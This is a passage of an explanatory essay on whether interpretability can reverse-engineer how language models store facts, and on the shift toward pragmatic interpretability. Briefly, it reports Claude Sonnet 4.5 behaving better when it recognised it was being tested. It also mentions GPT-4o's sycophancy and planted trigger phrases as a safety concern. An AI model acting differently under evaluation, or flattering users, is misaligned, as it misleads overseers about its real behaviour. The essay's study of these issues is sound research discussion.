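Here q is the query, kᵢ is a stored input, vᵢ is its answer and K measures how similar q and kᵢ are. The basic version gives an MLP layer random input weights and calculates its output weights directly from the facts. K is then approximately the squared dot product of q and kᵢ.

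Squaring the dot products solves the problem of swapped names. Suppose the memory stores Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as basketball players, and each name is the sum of two unrelated token vectors, scaled to length 1. "Michael Duncan" shares one token with each player, so its dot product with each is 0.5. Without squaring, "basketball" would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for Michael Duncan, as much as for Michael Jordan. With squaring, it scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while Michael Jordan still gets 1. Every stored fact adds a little interference like this to the others, which limits how many facts the layer can hold.

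The best version of this construction needs 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP layer, or at most 3 times as many when both are inside a one-layer transformer. There the layer also has to handle noisy inputs, because attention doesn't output exactly the stored vector. Garcia and colleagues tested this on artificial facts surrounded by junk tokens.

They also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, under a mild technical condition. This doesn't explain trained models, because it holds for practically any weights, including those of a layer that has memorised nothing. Like the table for each neuron, the description is always available. It moves whatever was hard to understand about the layer into the similarity measure. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a summary of the work by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, lists how pretrained models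 store facts as one of the open questions.

A challenge on the Alignment Forum in July 2026 came closer to the DeepMind team's problem. Linda Linsefors, an independent researcher, and Lucius Bushnaq, of the AI company Goodfire, asked readers to find, without gradient descent, weights that make a small network memorise random labels for pairs of tokens. In their experiments, combining the two tokens by adding their vectors worked at least as well as using attention. The network in the challenge therefore resembles a small version of the effective model, with one layer of neurons instead of five and no rules of thumb.

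Their own solution assigns several neurons to each label, and labels share neurons. For each fact, the input weights keep all of the correct label's neurons inactive while activating as many other neurons as possible. Each active neuron lowers the score of the labels it belongs to, so the correct label scores exactly zero and wrong labels usually score below zero. At 90% accuracy, a trained network of the same size stores about 9.7 times as many facts as this solution, or 3.5 times as many if gradient descent learns the solution's output weights. At 100% accuracy, the fully hand-coded version does worse, and the gap widens as the networks grow.

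This design is easy to understand, but training doesn't produce it. Trained networks seem to identify a label by the neurons that fire, not by those that stay silent, and their weights are much less uniform. In a later comment, one of the two researchers reported that AI agents had found hand-coded solutions that performed about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The agents' next task was to find solutions whose weights and activations also resemble those of trained networks. Meeting that goal would be more informative than matching performance alone, because very different designs can evidently store similar numbers of facts. So far, these constructions show only possible ways for a network to store facts, not how a trained language model does it.

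They also describe a single MLP layer, but lookup in a language model involves several. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let the vectors for the name pass through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers vectors from another person's name. They then searched for a set of layers that still produced "German" but would lose that answer if any layer were removed.

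For most facts, the model needed more than one layer, and those layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the usual one, that could produce the same answer. An explanation of how models actually store facts would have to cover how layers work together and why these alternatives exist. Hochman and colleagues conclude that storage and retrieval are "far from being well understood".

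### Learned features and weight components

Neurons may be the wrong units to study. Sparse autoencoders replace them with learned features, but the DeepMind team guessed in 2023 that these wouldn't help. If the memorisation argument is right, there may be no meaningful features between the name and the sport for an autoencoder to find. One reader also doubted that autoencoders would solve the problem, but thought a large enough one would probably find a "Michael Jordan" feature, because such a common name counts as a macrofeature. Although Michael Jordan is a single example in a list of 1,500 athletes, his name appears in a great many of a model's training texts, and recognising it helps to predict all of them.

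A "Michael Jordan" feature would still leave open how the neurons recognise the name. Researchers train transcoders to reproduce what an MLP layer does, not just to describe its activations. One transcoder feature could fire only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present, and then promote "basketball". Anthropic's circuit-tracing papers of 2025 used a version whose features can write to several later layers. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for a familiar name suppressed others that would have made the model say it didn't know. The model declined to answer when the name was an invented one, Michael Batkin. This explains how recognising a name affects what the model does next, but the recognition itself happens inside the learned features, which stand in for the original neurons.

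The replacement may be easier to understand partly because a transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it imitates. A transcoder can have a separate feature for Michael Jordan, whereas Pythia's neurons have to represent him jointly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that such replacements can carry out computations that the original network couldn't, and may therefore learn a different internal structure. In their extreme case, a replacement with a separate component for each training example reproduces every output perfectly, but it would be a "giant lookup table of the training dataset" and wouldn't show how the network works. This problem is hard to spot with memorised facts, because a table of athletes and their sports is also a correct summary of what the model has learned.

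Their alternative is to split up the model's own weights. The method looks for a way to write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, only a few of which matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one, should leave the output almost unchanged. This condition is meant to exclude the giant lookup table, since components made for one example would interfere with others.

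Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights and traced how it chooses gendered pronouns and closes brackets, but they did not present a case study of factual recall. Other researchers had used an earlier version on GPT-2 small and found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball", but a component for a sport may represent the answer without helping to look it up. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) has since scaled weight decomposition to Qwen-3-8B by tying each component to the features it reads or writes. The paper recovers a well-known circuit that works out which of two people a sentence refers to, and traces changes of meaning through the weights.

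Stored facts may be a hard case for these methods. Facts in superposition share weights and interfere slightly with each other, so an adversary that chooses which components to remove can combine many small interferences to change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss this problem in a toy example and don't know how much robustness to demand. In their language model, the damage was moderate after 20 steps of adversarial search but very large after 320. Their graphs show how strongly one component influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's answer from a graph alone. They leave to future work a detailed study of how components interact at the neurons' activation functions, which is where "Michael" and "Jordan" have to combine in Pythia.

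## Does the failure count against fully reverse-engineering language models?

Nanda and colleagues consider their failure meaningful evidence against the aim of reverse-engineering everything in a model, and say that failing at any one task should make researchers more pessimistic about the next. But the failure didn't make them much more pessimistic about whether interpretability can help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They think that for alignment, researchers can explain the parts of a model that matter most and treat others, which could include fact lookup, as black boxes, known only by their inputs and outputs.

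This position is reasonable if the early layers do little besides looking things up and if researchers can check their output. The evidence for the first condition is fairly good, at least for names, but the second is harder to meet.

### Treating the lookup as a black box

Researchers already study what a token embedding, such as the vector for "Jordan", represents and how later layers use it, without expecting to find a mechanism inside the embedding table. Nanda and colleagues suggest treating multi-token embeddings the same way, by studying how the vector at the end of a name represents sport, team and other attributes, and which later circuits use them. The team expects most of the computation that matters for alignment to happen in the middle and later layers anyway.

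The team acknowledges a limit to this comparison. A table of token embeddings has about 50,000 entries, but there are 2.5 billion possible two-token strings. One could even call a whole language model a lookup table from texts to predictions, which would explain nothing. The team avoids this by restricting the box to the names of known entities, a far smaller set. To use the same box for a whole model, one would first need a list of that model's known entities.

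The main reason to think little is lost is that the early layers barely respond to text before the name. If they don't use the question, they can't be reasoning about it, so adding facts about the name seems to be all they can do there. Google DeepMind's test with shortened passages gives some support for extending this to ordinary text. The vectors were much closer to the full-text ones when the model saw the last five tokens than when it saw only the current one, even just after layer 0, so the early layers make heavy use of nearby text. The comparison is needed because each layer adds only a small update, so high similarity alone could mean that the vectors consist mostly of the current token's embedding.

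The influence of distant text grew gradually between layers 0 and 10 and then roughly levelled off, so no early layer marks the end of local processing. Even in the earliest layers, the vectors computed with and without the distant text had a similarity of only just over 0.9. The square of the similarity gives the share of one vector's squared length that the other accounts for, which here is about 81%. If a vector held 100 independent pieces of information, about 19 would be missing without the distant text.

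Because of the exceptions for punctuation and common words, the evidence better supports treating the early layers as a black box at the end of a name than at every position. Google DeepMind suggests that a comma may hold a summary of the clause before it, whereas the model must first combine a fragment of a word with its neighbours. A researcher who treated the early layers as a lookup table at every position would miss such summaries.

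Other models seem to have a similar early stage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in several families of models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original next-token accuracy, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. They hypothesise that processing has four stages, the first of which combines nearby tokens. The result fits the idea that early layers have a distinct job, though deleting a layer can't show what that job is.

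A more serious problem appears in one of the DeepMind team's footnotes. Without knowing the mechanism, it may be hard to verify that researchers have found all the facts the early layers add. A probe for sport can find only sport, and it can't reveal an attribute that nobody thought to look for. The team's reply is that researchers can measure how much of the model's performance the known facts account for. They would remove the early layers' output, put back only the facts they know about, and calculate

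loss recovered = (L_removed − L_known) / (L_removed − L_full)

where L_full is the intact model's loss on typical text, L_removed is the loss without the layers' output, and L_known is the loss with the known facts restored. If these were 3.0, 5.0 and 3.1, the known facts would recover 95% of the loss.

This would be a good test of whether researchers had found most of what the layers add, but not of whether they had found everything. A fact that matters in one text in a million hardly affects the average, but it could still be important for safety, for example if someone had planted a trigger phrase in the training data. The Google DeepMind team later questioned such scores in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), writing that perfect recovery seems highly unrealistic and that it is unclear what a better but imperfect score means.

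### Does important reasoning depend on memorised facts?

Lawrence Chan, commenting on Nanda and colleagues' first post, agreed that memorisation is a big part of the reason to be pessimistic about ambitious interpretability. One of his examples was canary strings, random sequences that people put in documents to check whether a model has trained on those documents. Models can often recite some of these strings, and a random sequence has no macrofeatures to find.

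But Chan hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on memorisation that people can't interpret. Researchers might still recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they never understand how the model stores those facts or know what all of them are. Most of his remaining hope for ambitious interpretability was in uses that don't require understanding factual recall.

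The Goodfire researchers behind *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* offer a partial test, because they also removed the low-curvature components of a model's weights, which few texts depend on. Each component links one direction in a layer's input to one direction in its output, and they estimate its curvature as

λᵢ × μⱼ

where μⱼ measures how strongly the inputs vary along direction j, and λᵢ does the same for the gradients (the signals used in training) along direction i. They keep the components with the highest values until these add up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They made this edit in MLP layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and tested what it could still do.

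| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model could still use facts given in the prompt, but it was worse at recalling facts that weren't there. Recall dropped most for rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city changed little. The model also got somewhat worse at predicting text in general.

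Mathematics is a difficult case for Chan's hope. Goodfire's summary of the study, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, attributes most of the drop to errors in arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The answer depended on weights that the edit had damaged. The researchers don't know whether the model had memorised such sums or calculated them with specialised machinery. Either way, someone who understood only the general circuits could follow the model's plan and still fail to predict its answer.

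The study supports the idea that recall and reasoning are partly separable, which the black-box proposal depends on. But its edit didn't remove the kind of lookup that Nanda and colleagues studied. The edited layers come much later than the ones that look up sports in Pythia, and the model could still recall most of its facts. The edit also sorts weights by how many texts depend on them, not by how easily people can understand them, so the circuits that survived could be just as hard to interpret as the ones it removed.

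### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Nanda later reviewed the project for the forum's retrospective on posts from 2023, and called its results "fairly negative". He still thought the original idea was good, but he had mostly concluded that researchers should give up on this kind of reverse-engineering and try alternatives such as transcoders. He valued the project for moving him away from ambitious interpretability, though he wrote that he had also based this conclusion on other evidence. He added that the work had taken much longer than it should have, and that few people had built on it.

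In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. In its new approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a concrete task. They try simple methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

The team's main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour rate in existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. They got the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about what was happening in the model.

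Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt it had learned little from making them reconstruct activations more accurately, and simpler methods often did better in tests on practical tasks. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed far off because of superposition, especially across layers, and because models often compensate when researchers remove a component. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, which most existing techniques handle badly, but their behavior is more relevant to safety, which gives researchers better problems to study.

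The announcement doesn't mention *Fact Finding* in its text or footnotes, so it would be wrong to present the study as the cause of the team's change of direction. The study may well be one of the disappointments the team had in mind, since it was an attempt to understand superposition across several layers. But the team wrote far more about sparse autoencoders.

One footnote does resemble the black-box proposal. Google DeepMind's overall impression is that networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. It is willing to ignore the heuristics or put limits on their effect, though it says the decision to change course doesn't depend on this view. This is a bigger concession than the one in 2023, because a messy heuristic may help determine what the model does, whereas looking up a sport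 gives the rest of the model a fact to work with.

The team accepts that, strictly speaking, it recommends giving up on complete reverse-engineering. But it doesn't want everyone to stop, and describes the goal as one bet among several. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response from later that month, credits the pragmatic approach with recognising that ideas must be tested against actual behaviour, but says that both the pragmatic and ambitious approaches miss something.

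Other researchers objected to the reasoning behind this change of direction. Richard Ngo commented that asking how each project will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Rohin Shah, one of the four *Fact Finding* researchers, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

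Judging research by its results on tasks can also undervalue what it teaches people about how models work. Studying a model's internals usually takes more resources than prompting it, so the research may lose to less demanding methods. Google DeepMind partly allows for this by counting a successful prediction from a hypothesis as a result. *Fact Finding* would have qualified, since both of its hypotheses led to predictions that the team could test. But the team now recommends reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks and usually dropping it if there is still no suitable test after one extension. Under that rule, it might have stopped studying the five layers much sooner.

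### The wider case against full reverse-engineering

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a broader case against reverse-engineering AI models in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which doesn't mention *Fact Finding*. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also argue that nobody could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, because if that were possible, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A shorter explanation would also have to leave out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

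Hendrycks and Hiscott add that the methods have a poor record. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months in 2023 finding the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, used for a single task, but those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. Hendrycks later thanked Nanda for announcing the pragmatic turn openly and said the outcome had been foreseeable.

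Memorised facts seem to be a perfect example for the argument about compression, because no rule can shorten a list of unrelated facts. But the length of the list wasn't what defeated the DeepMind team. With three possible sports, the answers for 1,500 athletes take up

1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits

or about 300 bytes, plus the names. Anyone can read such a list. What the team couldn't explain was how the weights produce it. That is a separate difficulty, because a network with one neuron for each athlete would be inefficient but, as Nanda and colleagues point out, easy to interpret.

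An incompressible table of facts also doesn't show that reasoning is incompressible. A circuit that continues a repeated phrase works on many different texts, so a short description of it can explain a lot of behaviour. How far *Fact Finding* counts against understanding the rest of a model therefore depends on how much of the model is as incompressible as the table. That share could be much larger than stored facts alone if Google DeepMind is right about the long tail of heuristics, but none of these studies measures it.

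In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) disputes the claim that interpretability can't succeed. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but the DeepMind team could already read every weight in Pythia and repeat any experiment exactly, and it still failed. Biologists also explain a great deal without accounting for every molecule, so the comparison is a better argument for partial understanding than for complete reverse-engineering.

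Potts concedes that he can't point to a success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its circuits helped to fix it. The Sonnet 4.5 test later that year is closer to what he was looking for, but it didn't require reverse-engineering either.

A better defence of the ambitious aim is that the DeepMind team's search was small. Six or seven months is not much time for one person to spend on a problem this hard, and the team did most of the work before sparse autoencoders became popular. Nanda and colleagues write that they are nowhere near ruling out an understandable mechanism, and that there are probably many useful techniques they haven't considered. Their failure is better evidence that the problem is difficult than that it is impossible. The effort required is still discouraging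 for such a narrow problem. AI agents may reduce it, since they have already found hand-coded networks that store facts about as efficiently as trained ones.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding models a few days after the DeepMind announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he compares full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing a program's values gives only a few clues at a time. He also expects full understanding to be more useful for future AI systems that differ from current ones.

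Gao's evidence that the field is advancing comes from circuits for simple behaviours. The well-known 2022 circuit for working out which of two people a sentence refers to contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. By training new models whose circuits are sparse, Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. He thinks the method could probably be extended to existing models, and that researchers could eventually build an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

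This is progress, but it doesn't solve the DeepMind team's problem. The team wanted to explain a model trained in the ordinary way, and Gao's results come from models designed to be easier to explain. Facts may also be harder to explain than these behaviours, even in a sparse model, because storing many facts efficiently seems to require sharing neurons. Gao acknowledges that neurons picked at random from his models are much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. He also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, and that full understanding might not be possible.

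One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind. A person could look up only the details relevant to a question, but to be certain of the answer they would have to show that nothing else in the model changes it. Researchers who treat the fact lookup as a black box face the same difficulty when they try to show that they have found every fact. The reader thought that if Gao settled for answers that were well supported but not certain, his aim would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

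Researchers had not settled this question by late 2026. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says the field is guided by the belief that networks have a mechanism people can understand, and proposes that theorists help formalise the assumptions behind that belief. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, warns that researchers can find an MLP layer that retrieves facts about Paris without knowing whether other parts of the model do the same job. Most methods for finding circuits still explain the choice of a single token, and behaviour that develops over many tokens remains difficult to explain.
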